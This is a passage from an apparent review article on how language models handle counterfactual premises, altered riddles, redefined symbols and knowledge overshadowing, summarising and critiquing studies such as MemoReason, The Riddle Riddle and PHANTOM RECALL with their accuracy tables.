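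Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, used less ambiguous instructions. They gave 11 models logical arguments and other reasoning problems from six datasets, and told them to reason only from the premises and disregard factual correctness. Accuracy averaged 72 percent when the content agreed with the models' prior knowledge and 58 percent when it conflicted. Unclear wording therefore can't explain the whole effect, at least in models of that generation, such as GPT-4o and o3-mini.

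The gap varied greatly with the form of the argument. It was very small for plain chains (A implies B, B implies C, so A implies C) and exceeded 30 points for some forms that involve negation, such as "A or B; not A; therefore B". Adding steps to an argument did not widen the gap. The cactus question is also a plain chain, but the model has to supply the link from deserts to cacti. Since models handle such chains well when both links are in the prompt, the collapse in the rain experiment probably comes more from having to recall the missing link, or from the wording, than from having to accept an odd premise.

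Joishy and colleagues' comparison may also exaggerate the harm done by conflict, because it covers valid arguments. When the conclusion of a valid argument is also true in the real world, a model can answer correctly by recognising the conclusion and ignoring the logic, so the 72 percent may include some correct answers reached this way. Asking the model first whether the conclusion was believable, and then whether it followed, halved the gap to 7 points. A model that lacked the logical ability would hardly benefit from this, so the problem seems to be keeping belief and logic apart.

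### Can training fix it?

Yamin and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 160 counterfactual examples with worked explanations. Its accuracy rose to about 90 percent on premises that added new information, but only marginally on those that contradicted the model's memory. They suspected that OpenAI's post-training, which rewards factual answers, partly caused this difficulty. To study the problem without the effects of post-training, they built small models from scratch using the transformer, the network design behind all the models in these studies.

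The small models learned an invented world of entities joined by relations. Training covered every single-step fact (entity 1 has relation A to entity 2) and some two-step facts, and continued until the models could work out two-step facts they had never seen. A second round taught them to answer two-step questions after a premise that changed one fact. The premise changed the first step in a third of the examples and the second step in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest.

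Early in the second round, a model learned to repeat the entity named in the premise. This gives the right answer whenever the premise changes the last step, as in the Eiffel Tower question. Accuracy on those questions got worse as training continued. Accuracy on questions with irrelevant premises never became good, even though they made up a third of the training examples. As a control, Yamin and colleagues taught the same kind of model to write out both steps of ordinary questions. It reached 100 percent accuracy, so a second round of training doesn't in itself destroy what a model knows. Mixing counterfactual examples into the first round worked much better and brought accuracy close to 100 percent even on the hardest of the three kinds.

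These small models over-applied the premise, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 had the most trouble with premises that contradicted their knowledge. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to the commercial models' training in factuality. That explanation is hard to reconcile with how readily both older and newer assistants accept a single false statement.

*Better Think Thrice* (2026) traces the difficulty to the training data instead. Models learn from questions paired with factual answers, and the data almost never includes the answer that would be right if the premise were different. The success of mixing counterfactuals into early training fits this explanation. However, ordinary training text contains many novels, thought experiments and regrets, so large models do train on hypothetical situations, though these are seldom paired with the real ones.

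Transformers can certainly learn counterfactual reasoning when no stored fact gets in the way. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small ones on number problems. Each prompt lists pairs of numbers that follow

$$y = \beta x + u,$$

where the slope $\beta$ is the same for every pair in the prompt and $u$ is a random disturbance that differs from pair to pair. The prompt then picks one pair and asks what $y$ would have been if $x$ had been some other value $x'$. The model has to estimate the slope from the examples, work out the disturbance for the chosen pair, and keep that disturbance fixed while it changes $x$:

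$$y' = \beta x' + (y - \beta x).$$

For instance, if the slope is 2 and the chosen pair is (3, 7), the disturbance is 1, and changing $x$ to 5 gives 11. With enough examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer came close to the lowest possible error. The task involves the same kind of operation as moving Paris to Italy and leaving the tower in Paris, but here the prompt contains all the necessary information, and training has not already taught the model an answer.

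### Unfamiliar or contradictory?

A passage that departs from the facts can be difficult for a model because its content conflicts with what the model has learned, as when London is the capital of Poland, or because its content is unfamiliar, as when the passage describes an invented country called Velanthor. With an accurate passage about Poland, the model can also draw on what it has learned, but it loses that help with either kind of altered passage.

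Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) mix all of these effects in *CRiT-QA*. They took questions that require several facts in a row, such as who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, and had a language model rewrite the supporting passages, replacing every intermediate answer with an invented one. They left the questions unchanged and told the models to use only the passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of exactly correct answers fell from 59.1 to 50.9 percent, and that of the small model Qwen2.5-7B fell from 35.0 to 24.8 percent. Adding passages that plausibly pointed to wrong answers lowered the rates by a further 3.1 and 5.5 points.

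Yun and colleagues attribute the first drop to the difficulty of overriding memorised facts. But they also note that one model could answer the *UHF* question without a passage, so the original scores include help from memory. The new names were also unfamiliar, and the rewriting may have made some passages harder to follow.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) separate these effects better in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 documents, mostly Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, and wrote 12 questions about each, 1,200 in all. Then they made ten fictitious variants of every document by replacing the names, numbers and dates and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. Written rules kept each variant coherent, so that casualties still added up to the stated total and events stayed in order. An AI model drafted the annotations and 15 people checked them, correcting almost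 half of the questions and answers.

In one variant, Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" forms in 1949. The original is evidently an article on France, which was liberated from German occupation in 1944 and founded its Fifth Republic in 1958. When asked how many years passed between the two events, a model should answer 14 for the original and 11 for the variant. A model that only reads the dates and subtracts should find both versions equally easy.

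All nine models did worse on the fictitious documents. On reasoning questions whose answers changed, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points, a statistically significant drop for every model. The losses were smaller across all the questions, which included those whose answer stayed the same and those that the document could not answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best performer, fell from 95.7 to 92.3 percent, which means its error rate rose by more than three quarters, from 4.3 to 7.7 percent.

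| Model | Loss on reasoning questions (points) | Loss on look-up questions (points) | Wrong reasoning answers out of 3,000 | Reported shortcut rate (percent) | Largest possible share of real-world answers among the wrong ones (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8 | 3.1 | 325 | 2.0 | 18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8.0 | 7.8 | 389 | 1.3 | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.0 | 7.0 | 429 | 2.2 | 15 |
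| Qwen3.5-27B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 587 | 1.2 | 6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 646 | 1.1 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6.5 | 5.4 | 745 | 2.3 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 1.9 | 887 | 3.2 | 11 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 8.1 | 9.3 | 994 | 1.0 | 3 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 7.8 | 6.0 | 1,634 | 2.5 | 5 |

The look-up questions in the third column ask for something the document states outright. The average loss is 5.5 points on these questions and 7.2 on reasoning questions. Tighidet and colleagues present their result as an effect on reasoning, but most of the loss occurs even when the model only has to find the answer and repeat it. One possible reason is that invented names are hard to process, since a word like "Velanthor" splits into several rare tokens. Claude and Llama are exceptions and lose far more on reasoning than on look-up.

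### How much does the conflict add?

When Tighidet and colleagues replaced every name and number in a document, little was left that conflicted with what a model had memorized. They also softened phrases such as "the greatest sprinter" that would have given away the real person. Replacing only some of the names and numbers creates conflict, because the document then contains false statements about real people and places. They tested this with seven of the models, replacing from 10 to 90 percent in steps. Accuracy was lowest when between 50 and 80 percent had been replaced, and in six of the seven models it recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points at full replacement. Claude scored 91.9 percent at 80 percent replacement and 92.3 percent at full replacement.

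Such a small recovery could be chance. The comparison also understates the possible role of conflict, because a document with 80 percent of its details replaced is more familiar than one with all of them replaced. If the loss from unfamiliarity grew in proportion to the share of details replaced, it would explain 2.7 of the 3.8 points Claude lost at 80 percent, and conflict might explain the other 1.1. By this rough estimate, unfamiliar content does more harm than conflicting content, but nobody knows whether the loss grows in proportion.

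Another experiment changed only the numbers and dates, or only the names, using 400 questions whose correct answers stayed the same throughout. Qwen3.5-35B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed, which directly contradicts what it learned in training about the named subject. OLMo 3 7B Instruct lost almost nothing in that condition but lost 3.8 points when only the names changed. So this kind of conflict can lower scores even when the correct answer is the real-world one, but it doesn't in every model.

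### What the wrong answers are

If memory overrode the document, the wrong answers should often be the real-world ones, such as 14 years for Velanthor. Tighidet and colleagues call such answers shortcuts and report rates of 1.0 to 3.2 percent on reasoning questions. Each rate is an average over all questions, and questions that a model never got wrong count as zero. This lowers the average, so the rates are not exactly shares of the wrong answers.

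Their counts put bounds on the true share of wrong answers that give the real-world fact. Claude's rate of 2.0 percent means that on six of the 300 questions, every wrong answer was the real-world one. Those questions account for between 6 of Claude's 325 wrong answers (about 2 percent), if it got only one variant of each wrong, and 60 (18 percent), if it got all ten wrong. The last column of the table gives this upper limit for each model. Even at the limit, more than four fifths of the wrong answers are something other than the real-world fact, so the main conclusion holds.

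The rates hardly changed when Tighidet and colleagues kept the real names and altered only the numbers and dates, ranging from 2.0 to 3.2 percent in four models. (The upper limit for Claude rises to 28 percent.) A low rate with fictitious names alone would be less surprising, because such names might not lead models to recall the real facts. Tighidet and colleagues also counted how often the replaced names occur in the public training text of OLMo 3 7B Think. Documents with more common names did not show a larger loss (the correlation was −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero). Averaging over all the names in a document is a crude measure, but neither result supports the idea that models revert to whatever occurred together in training.

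Letting a model reason more can raise its accuracy, but it doesn't close the gap between original and fictitious documents. OLMo 3 7B Think, which reasons before it answers, beat the Instruct version by 15.0 points on the original reasoning questions and by 12.6 on the fictitious ones, so its gap is 2.4 points wider. GPT-OSS-20B, which lets developers set the amount of reasoning, had a gap of 3.1 points at the low setting and 4.4 at medium and high, a difference that could be due to chance. It was also less accurate at high than at medium on both kinds of document.

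A related problem arises with facts that have changed since a model was trained. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics. One requires knowing where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, which a model will get wrong if it still takes Rishi Sunak to be prime minister. They first asked a model ten times about each fact a problem required, then supplied the facts it usually got wrong. The correct facts helped surprisingly little, and models sometimes did worse with them than without them. In some cases a model failed to use the new fact, and in others it used the fact but reasoned badly.

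This shows that the difficulty extends beyond invented premises, but it is weaker evidence about conflict than Feng and colleagues suggest. They count a fact as conflicting whenever the model's most frequent answer is wrong, even if the model has no firm belief about it. They also found that performance fell as they supplied more facts. But in that test they gave the model the missing facts for several questions at once, most of them irrelevant to the one it was answering, and irrelevant text can change a model's answers even when it contradicts nothing.

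### Hedging, inventing and losing the thread

Some counterfactual questions have no definite answer, and a model should say so. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) includes such questions among its 5,147 problems about cause and effect. In the counterfactual problems, the model has to decide whether a claim is valid, invalid or dependent on information missing from the description. One claim is that Portland's basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan. Jordan won six with Chicago, but he had different teammates and a different coach there, so the correct answer is that one can't tell.

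GPT-5.2 answered 59.5 percent of 200 such problems correctly. Its most common error, at 15 percent, was over-hedging, which means answering that information was missing when the description was sufficient. In 5.5 percent of cases, its answer included a causal mechanism with no basis in the description. The older Claude Haiku 3.5 made that error in 34 percent of cases and over-hedged in 8 percent. Because the descriptions contain everything needed to judge the claim, these errors reveal little about how models handle conflicts between a prompt and what they have memorized.

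In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 220 open questions with no single right answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.4 judged the replies by breaking each one into claims and causal links, checking whether the text supported each link, and scoring the whole reply against a list of points for that question. GPT-5.5 scored 64.6 out of 100, Claude 59.1 and Gemini 56.3. The judge's scores agreed fairly well with those of human graders, though GPT-5.4 comes from the same company as GPT-5.5.

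Wang and colleagues then examined the faults in replies that scored below 60. The most common fault in all six models was skipping the causal steps between the premise and a distant consequence, which occurred in 49 to 70 percent of these replies. Drifting from the premise back towards the real world was rarer, at 14.5 percent for GPT-5.5, 30 percent for Claude and 39 percent for Gemini. Interference from memory should produce this drift, so the figures suggest that such interference still happens but is not the main weakness. It is less clear that the counterfactual premise causes the skipped steps, because Wang and colleagues did not ask for comparable essays about the real world, such as what smartphones did to society, and those might skip just as many.

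## Do models notice a changed rule in a familiar puzzle or task?

Some prompts copy a well-known puzzle, task or thought experiment but change one detail. For example, Schrödinger's cat may already be dead when it goes into the box. The change often makes the question easier for a careful reader, but language models frequently answer the original question. On altered riddles, nine recent models were wrong about half the time, and most of their errors involved a trick that the riddle no longer needed. Models do better when the prompt gives a familiar word or symbol a new meaning, though results vary greatly with the model and the instructions.

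### The horse called Friday

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. This is possible because Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the departure day to Monday. Three days after Friday is Monday, so nothing needs explaining, but a model that has learned the riddle may still answer that Friday is the horse.

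To see how often models make this kind of mistake, they collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each, so that a plain reading gives the answer. Four of the pairs, in shortened form:

| Real riddle | Trick answer | Altered version | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. How? | They are grandfather, father and son | They catch four fish | There are four people |
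| Six people each take one of six eggs, yet one egg is still in the basket. How? | The last person took the basket with the egg in it | Five people each take one | Nobody took the sixth |
| I speak without a mouth and hear without ears. What am I? | An echo | I speak with a mouth and hear with ears | A person |
| Which room is safest: the one with a fire, an assassin, or a lion that hasn't eaten in three years? | The lion's, because it has starved | The first room is empty, and the lion hasn't eaten in three days | The empty room |

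Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, for 5,400 responses. The prompt called the items word problems and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether each answer was right and whether it relied on a trick or on a literal reading. A person checked 240 of these verdicts and largely agreed with them. The models answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones.

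| Model | Real riddles it could recite almost word for word (percent) | Correct on real riddles (percent) | Correct on altered riddles (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
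| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 10 points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 63. After a statistical adjustment for differences between riddles, they scored 91 and 30 percent respectively on the altered ones. Of the wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8 percent relied on a trick, whereas real-world answers made up less than a fifth of each model's errors on the fictitious documents of Tighidet and colleagues. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, since a trick answer need not be the original riddle's answer. But the gap may also arise because an altered riddle keeps nearly all of the wording that could remind a model of the original.

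Fascendini and colleagues' main scoring was lenient. In the altered version of the cowboy riddle they tested, the man arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and "the horse is called Sunday" counts as a correct answer. This is logically possible, since the horse could have any name, but nothing in the prompt supports it, so it is a faithfulness hallucination under the usual definition. Overall, 49.7 percent of responses to altered riddles used an unnecessary trick, and the published rates imply that about 5 percent used one and still counted as correct.

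### Remembering the original

If models fall back on what they have learned, those that know a riddle well should do better on the original and worse on an altered version. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. All nine models completed the echo riddle almost perfectly, but there were other riddles that no model could recite.

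Better recall of a riddle helped models solve the original but made them worse at solving the altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in how closely a model reproduced a riddle multiplied its odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the altered version by 0.76. The latter would lower a success rate of 50 percent to about 43 percent. A model that was just bad at reasoning should do badly on both versions, so this result is good evidence that the memorised riddle itself interferes.

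Recall is far from the whole explanation, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each recite 43 percent of the riddles, yet one solved 86 percent of the altered versions and the other 35 percent. The tempting answer may come from memory in both models, but only one of them usually rejects it. Among the other seven models, however, only the three that could recite the fewest riddles solved more than half of the altered ones.

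### Does the question ask for a trick?

A model that looks for a trick in an altered riddle might be responding sensibly to the form of the question. People seldom ask how something is possible unless it seems impossible, so a reader may reasonably suspect a trick when a prompt asks how one egg can be left after five people have each taken one of six. Nine of the 30 altered riddles keep a question of this kind, and ten more end with "What am I?", "What is it?" or "Who is she?".

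Fascendini and colleagues gave the same riddles to 100 adults, who each saw three real and three altered ones, and found the reverse pattern. People solved 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones. They used a trick on only 11.6 percent of the altered riddles, so the wording doesn't force an attentive reader to look for a catch.

The comparison is less fair than it looks, however. The analysis excluded responses from people who already knew the riddle, so the remaining participants had no memorised answer to mislead them. The models had often memorised the riddle, and their responses stayed in. Someone who has known since childhood that Friday is the horse might make the same mistake as a model. People also had unlimited time and could think before writing anything down, while the models answered with their thinking modes off, according to Fascendini and colleagues.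 (They switched thinking off explicitly only for Qwen and left the other models' settings at their defaults. If a provider's default allows some reasoning before the answer, that model had an advantage.)

Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if expecting a trick is a reasonable statistical guess, a model that makes this guess has not checked whether the riddle needs one. This is convincing for some items, such as the one answered with "an echo", because something with a mouth, ears and a body cannot be an echo even if the question sounds like a riddle. It is less convincing for the cowboy riddle, where the trick answer doesn't contradict anything.

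One could test whether the trick answers come from the form of the question or from memory of the riddle by writing questions that have the same form but no famous original. For example: "Anna had six pencils and gave away five. How is it possible that she has one left?" If models invented tricks here too, the cause would be the form. If they answered plainly but still got the egg question wrong, the cause would be their memory of the egg riddle. Fascendini and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified which features of a riddle trigger the trick answers.

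### Starving lions and colliding ants

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on older models. They took 25 classic puzzles, hand-wrote 149 variants with different answers, and gave them to eleven models. In one puzzle, a man has to measure out exactly four litres by pouring water between jugs. In the variant, one jug already holds four litres, so he doesn't need to pour.

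The models solved nearly all of the original puzzles but did much worse on the variants. OpenAI's o3 got 59.7 percent right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3 and GPT-4o 29.5. The five open models ranged from 22.1 percent for Mistral 7B to 49.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

In one variant of the starving lions puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room with a fire in a fireplace, a room of trained gunmen, and a room of lions that haven't eaten in three days. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all chose the lions. Their answers repeated the phrase "three days" and included the claim that lions would be dead or harmless after so long without food. This is false, since lions often go several days between meals. The models processed the changed detail at least well enough to repeat it, but they kept the memorised answer and added a false claim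 to make it fit, which is a hallucination by any of the usual definitions.

Other variants are less clear. In the classic ant puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. Two of the eight possible combinations avoid a collision (all clockwise or all anticlockwise), so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which makes the chance zero. The models answered 3/4. But a random pick needs more than one option, so the wording looks like a mistake in copying the original. In one reply, the model explicitly interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". That is a reasonable way to treat a garbled question, and it lets a user who disagrees see how the model read it.

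The graders were told to accept only the official answer, even when another was plausible. In one variant, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without getting its fur wet, and the official answer is that the dog is bald. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be disagreements about odd puzzles. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to "phantom recall", meaning that a model reproduces a memorised solution that no longer fits. They give persuasive examples but no count, because their error categories record whether each step has a sound premise and conclusion, not whether the final answer is the original puzzle's.

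They also write that models do much worse than people on the variants, but the study contains no results from people solving the puzzles. Its "human" accuracy figures are the models' scores when graded by three people instead of by a program.

A stricter prompt helped somewhat. It told the model to read the problem twice, list what was given, work step by step and check the answer, and not to use memorised solutions or "standard" interpretations that the text did not state. The open models' accuracy on the variants rose by between 4.7 points (Llama, from 30.9 to 35.6 percent) and 10.1 points (InternLM, from 26.8 to 36.9 percent). Qwen, the best of them, reached 56.4 percent, so it still got more than two in five variants wrong. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report a gain of about 10 percent for the closed models.

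### Sums in base 9 and redefined symbols

A riddle has one memorable answer, while a task such as addition has a procedure that works for any input. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, asked whether models learn such procedures in a general form or only under the usual conditions. They describe a task as a function

$$f_w : X \to Y,$$

which turns an input into an output under a set of conditions $w$. Changing $w$ changes the right answers but leaves the method of reasoning the same. In ordinary base-10 arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9, one carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 5 gives 3 and carry 1, and the total is 63.

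"Reasoning or Reciting?" tests models on eleven familiar tasks with altered rules. One uses ThonPy, a made-up programming language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. Another swaps the starting positions of the knights and bishops on a chessboard, and a third changes the tuning of one or two guitar strings. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early Claude and Google's PaLM-2 scored better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but always well below their scores on the standard versions.

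A model might fail because it didn't understand the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added an easier question about each rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one (after 18, the correct answer is 20). A model that passes this check but fails the sums has understood the rule but can't apply it reliably.

A lower score in base 9 shows that the skill partly depends on the usual conditions. It doesn't show that the model is reciting, because people who grew up with base 10 also find base 9 harder, having practiced it less. To show that the old answer overrides the new one, researchers would have to count how many of the wrong answers to 27 + 35 are 62, the base-10 answer.

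*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) makes the stronger claim that models consistently recite what they have memorised when they meet rules contrary to fact. It tested two small models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for correct answers. On problems with such rules, their accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 percent and from 64.2 to 36.0 percent. In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, so 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20 instead of 14. The model ignored the change and calculated in the usual order. But "consistently" is too strong, because the models still solved 41 and 36 percent of the problems.

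Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, tested redefined symbols on newer models. They call the error semantic override: the prompt gives a symbol a new meaning and the model uses the old one. Their clearest example comes from Boolean algebra, where every letter is either true (1) or false (0). Normally $AB$ means "both A and B", $A + B$ means "A or B or both", and $A'$ means "not A". The prompt redefines $AB$ as $A + B$ and asks the model to simplify $AB + A'B$. With the usual meanings, the answer is $B$. With the new one,

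$$AB + A'B = (A + B) + (A' + B) = 1,$$

because either A or not-A is always true. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered $B$. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 applied the new definition.

Claude failed on a different item, which stated that a NAND gate, a basic component of computer circuits, outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. That describes an AND gate, and NAND does the opposite. Claude rejected the statement and used the standard meaning, which Thota and colleagues count as an error if the prompt's definitions take priority. But a teacher who found the same sentence in a student's work would want this correction, so the item is as ambiguous as the bare statement about Poland's capital.

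The test has only 30 items, on which the models scored 90, 90 and 80 percent. Redefined symbols were the hardest category, at 85.7 percent for Claude and GPT and 71.4 percent for Gemini. These percentages imply seven items, so the three models made four errors in 21 answers. Thota and colleagues show that models from late 2025 still made such mistakes on short, simple problems. But four errors are too few to estimate how much a redefinition raises the error rate, and the test had no matched items with the standard meanings for comparison.

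### When "programmer" means "apple"

Wu, Court and Elsner (2026), in *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?*, ran a much larger test of redefinition, using translation from Mandarin to English. Their prompts gave each of 150 everyday Mandarin nouns a new meaning. For example, they redefined *mǎnóng* ("programmer") to mean "apple". Nine models translated sentences containing these nouns. Some sentences suited the familiar meaning, such as one about employment, and others suited the new one, such as one about ripeness.

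The models used the new meaning in 75.1 percent of the translations and the familiar one in 19.0 percent, and most of the rest contained neither word. They used the new meaning in 85.9 percent of the sentences that suited it and 64.3 percent of those that suited the old one. When the two meanings belonged to the same category and fitted the sentence equally well, as with two fruits, the rate was 79.6 percent. So the models did not use the new meaning only when the familiar one would have made the sentence absurd.

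Familiarity had the effect that a theory based on training co-occurrence predicts, but it was small. Models adopted the new meaning for 70.9 percent of the most common nouns and 79.0 percent of the rarest. The counts come from a general collection of Chinese text, so they only approximate what each model saw in training. The way the prompt introduced the definition made a much larger difference:

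| How the prompt introduces the new meaning | Translations that use it (percent) |
|---|---|
| An instruction to rely on ordinary Mandarin and ignore newly created rules | 59.7 |
| A rule in a language game | 71.7 |
| A feature of a newly documented variety of Mandarin | 77.5 |
| A bare dictionary entry | 82.0 |
| An instruction to use the entry even if it conflicts with standard Mandarin | 84.5 |

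The language game is the closest equivalent here to a prompt that begins with "suppose". Models followed the game rule about 10 points less often than the bare entry, so an open invitation to pretend did not make them more willing to accept a strange definition. A game may sound less like a source of information about a language, but the reason is uncertain because the five introductions differ in several ways. Replacing "means" with "may mean" lowered the overall rate at which models followed the definition from 75.1 to 57.3 percent, so they responded to how firmly it was worded.

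Repeating the definition up to five times in one place did not help. Stating it once before the task and once after the Mandarin sentence raised the rate to 86.6 percent, compared with 75.5 percent when both copies were in the middle.

The models differed even more, ranging from 24.7 percent for the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 98.0 percent for the largest Gemma. In all four families with two sizes, the larger model followed the definition more often, whereas in the test on capitals the larger models gave the memorised answer more often. This may be because following a dictionary entry is part of the translation task and larger models are better at following instructions, while the capitals test gave models raw text to continue.

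Wu, Court and Elsner also had the models translate the sentences without any new definition. The models gave the familiar translation 85.6 percent of the time in suitable sentences and 71.0 percent in unsuitable ones, so an odd sentence alone can push a model away from a word's usual meaning. In the cases where models had given the familiar translation without the definition, they still adopted the new meaning 71.9 percent of the time once they were given it, so most of the effect comes from the definition.

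### Does more reasoning help?

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has a chance to notice that the ants all walk the same way. Results from Mukhopadhyay and colleagues suggest that reasoning first helps. They compared a "thinking" model with a "non-thinking" one from each of three companies. OpenAI's o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed. The gap was much smaller for Google's models (33 against 18) and Anthropic's (37 against 25). But the two models in each pair may differ in much more than whether they reason first.

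Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, varied how much the same model reasoned. They used small models that had learned to reason by imitating larger models' written solutions, and asked them questions such as "What is 6 + 3 in base-7?". The answer is 12, because nine is one seven and two ones. By default, the models mostly worked straight through to an answer without checking it. Forcing replies to begin with "Okay" made the models reason for longer and review their own steps, which improved performance by up to 60 percent.

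The models could therefore do the arithmetic but often approached it the wrong way. They made the opposite mistake on questions about capital cities, where they reasoned at length by default but did better when the reply began with "To", which led to a short answer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that irrelevant features of the wording influence which approach these models take. If that also holds for larger models, they may answer a question quickly because its wording resembles a familiar riddle.

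In the translation test, reasoning had opposite effects on different models. Wu, Court and Elsner reran their prompts with reasoning turned on for GPT-5.5 and two sizes of Qwen3. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 used the new meaning in 29.1 percent of translations when the prompt told it to ignore new rules. With reasoning, this fell to zero, and the model still followed the definition more than 99 percent of the time under the other four introductions.

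By contrast, Qwen3-8B's overall use of the new meanings rose from 56.7 to 98.6 percent, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 88.4 to 99.6 percent. Rates this high are possible only if the models also followed the definitions they were told to ignore. Even if Qwen3-8B used the new meaning every time under the other four introductions, it must have used it at least 93 percent of the time when told to ignore it. For Qwen3-32B, the minimum is almost 98 percent.

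Reasoning thus nearly eliminated the familiar translation from the Qwen models' answers, even where it was correct. The prompt may be partly responsible. It tells the model to ignore any newly created rule, and in the next sentence says that the word means "apple". A reader could take that statement as the latest information instead of as the rule to ignore. GPT-5.5 resolved this ambiguity as intended, but Qwen did not. Wu, Court and Elsner coded only the final translations, so their results don't show where the Qwen models' reasoning went wrong.

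The altered riddles still lack a comparable test, because Fascendini and colleagues collected no responses with thinking modes on. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which is more recent, doesn't provide one. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find simple, keeping only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right on every repeat of every variant of a question. Of all the wrong answers, 73 percent involved reading an image.

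The questions were new, however, and the variants were versions of each other, so a model had no famous original to confuse them with. Only eight of the 544 questions concern cause and effect or hypothetical situations, so a model could fail all eight and still score above 98 percent. Kelly and colleagues show that the best models of late 2026 seldom get easy text questions wrong. That result doesn't show whether those models would still say that Friday is the horse, but the 30 riddle pairs would be an easy way to test it.

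## Do generic descriptions drown out specific conditions?

A model can also fall back on a familiar answer when the prompt resembles no famous puzzle. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a Qwen chat model for a very famous African researcher in machine learning, and it named Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, a Paris-born Canadian, is one of the best-known people in the field, so he fits every part of the request except "African", which the model seems to have ignored. The example is less clear than it looks, because his parents came from Morocco. In another of their examples, a model names Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader, as a famous singer there.

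Both are cases of knowledge overshadowing, and Zhang and colleagues propose a formula for how often it happens. Small models trained on lopsided data make this error, and they make it more often as the data become more lopsided. The formula is less well supported, and the evidence on large assistants consists mostly of single examples.

### Five events in Dubai and one in Istanbul

One of Zhang and colleagues' training sets contains six short texts that each ask where an event happened and then describe a different invented event. The answer is Dubai for five events and Istanbul for the sixth. A model that learns to answer "Dubai" to any question of this form will be right five times out of six. Zhang and colleagues use "overshadowing" to describe the model also answering "Dubai" for the sixth event.

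In general, there are $m$ popular statements and $n$ rarer ones, and all of them share some tokens $X$ (here, the question). Each popular statement adds its own tokens $x_a$ and ends in the answer $Y_a$, while each rarer one adds $x_b$ and ends in $Y_b$. The relative hallucination rate compares how often the model gives the popular answer where it is wrong with how often it gives that answer where it is right:

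$$R = \frac{HR}{RR} = \frac{p(Y_a \mid X, x_b)}{p(Y_a \mid X, x_a)}.$$

For instance, a model that answers "Dubai" for 90 percent of the Dubai events and 45 percent of the Istanbul events has an $R$ of 50 percent. Dividing by the recall rate $RR$ adjusts for models that have barely learned the popular answer. $R$ does not count other mistakes, such as placing the sixth event in Paris.

When overshadowing is complete, the model makes the same predictions with the condition $x_b$ as without it. This suggests testing for overshadowing by deleting the condition and checking whether the predictions change. CoDA, a decoding method from the same study, builds on that test. Subsequence association, a more general measure, is how much more likely an output becomes when a given set of tokens appears in the prompt, so it doesn't require dividing statements into popular and rare ones.

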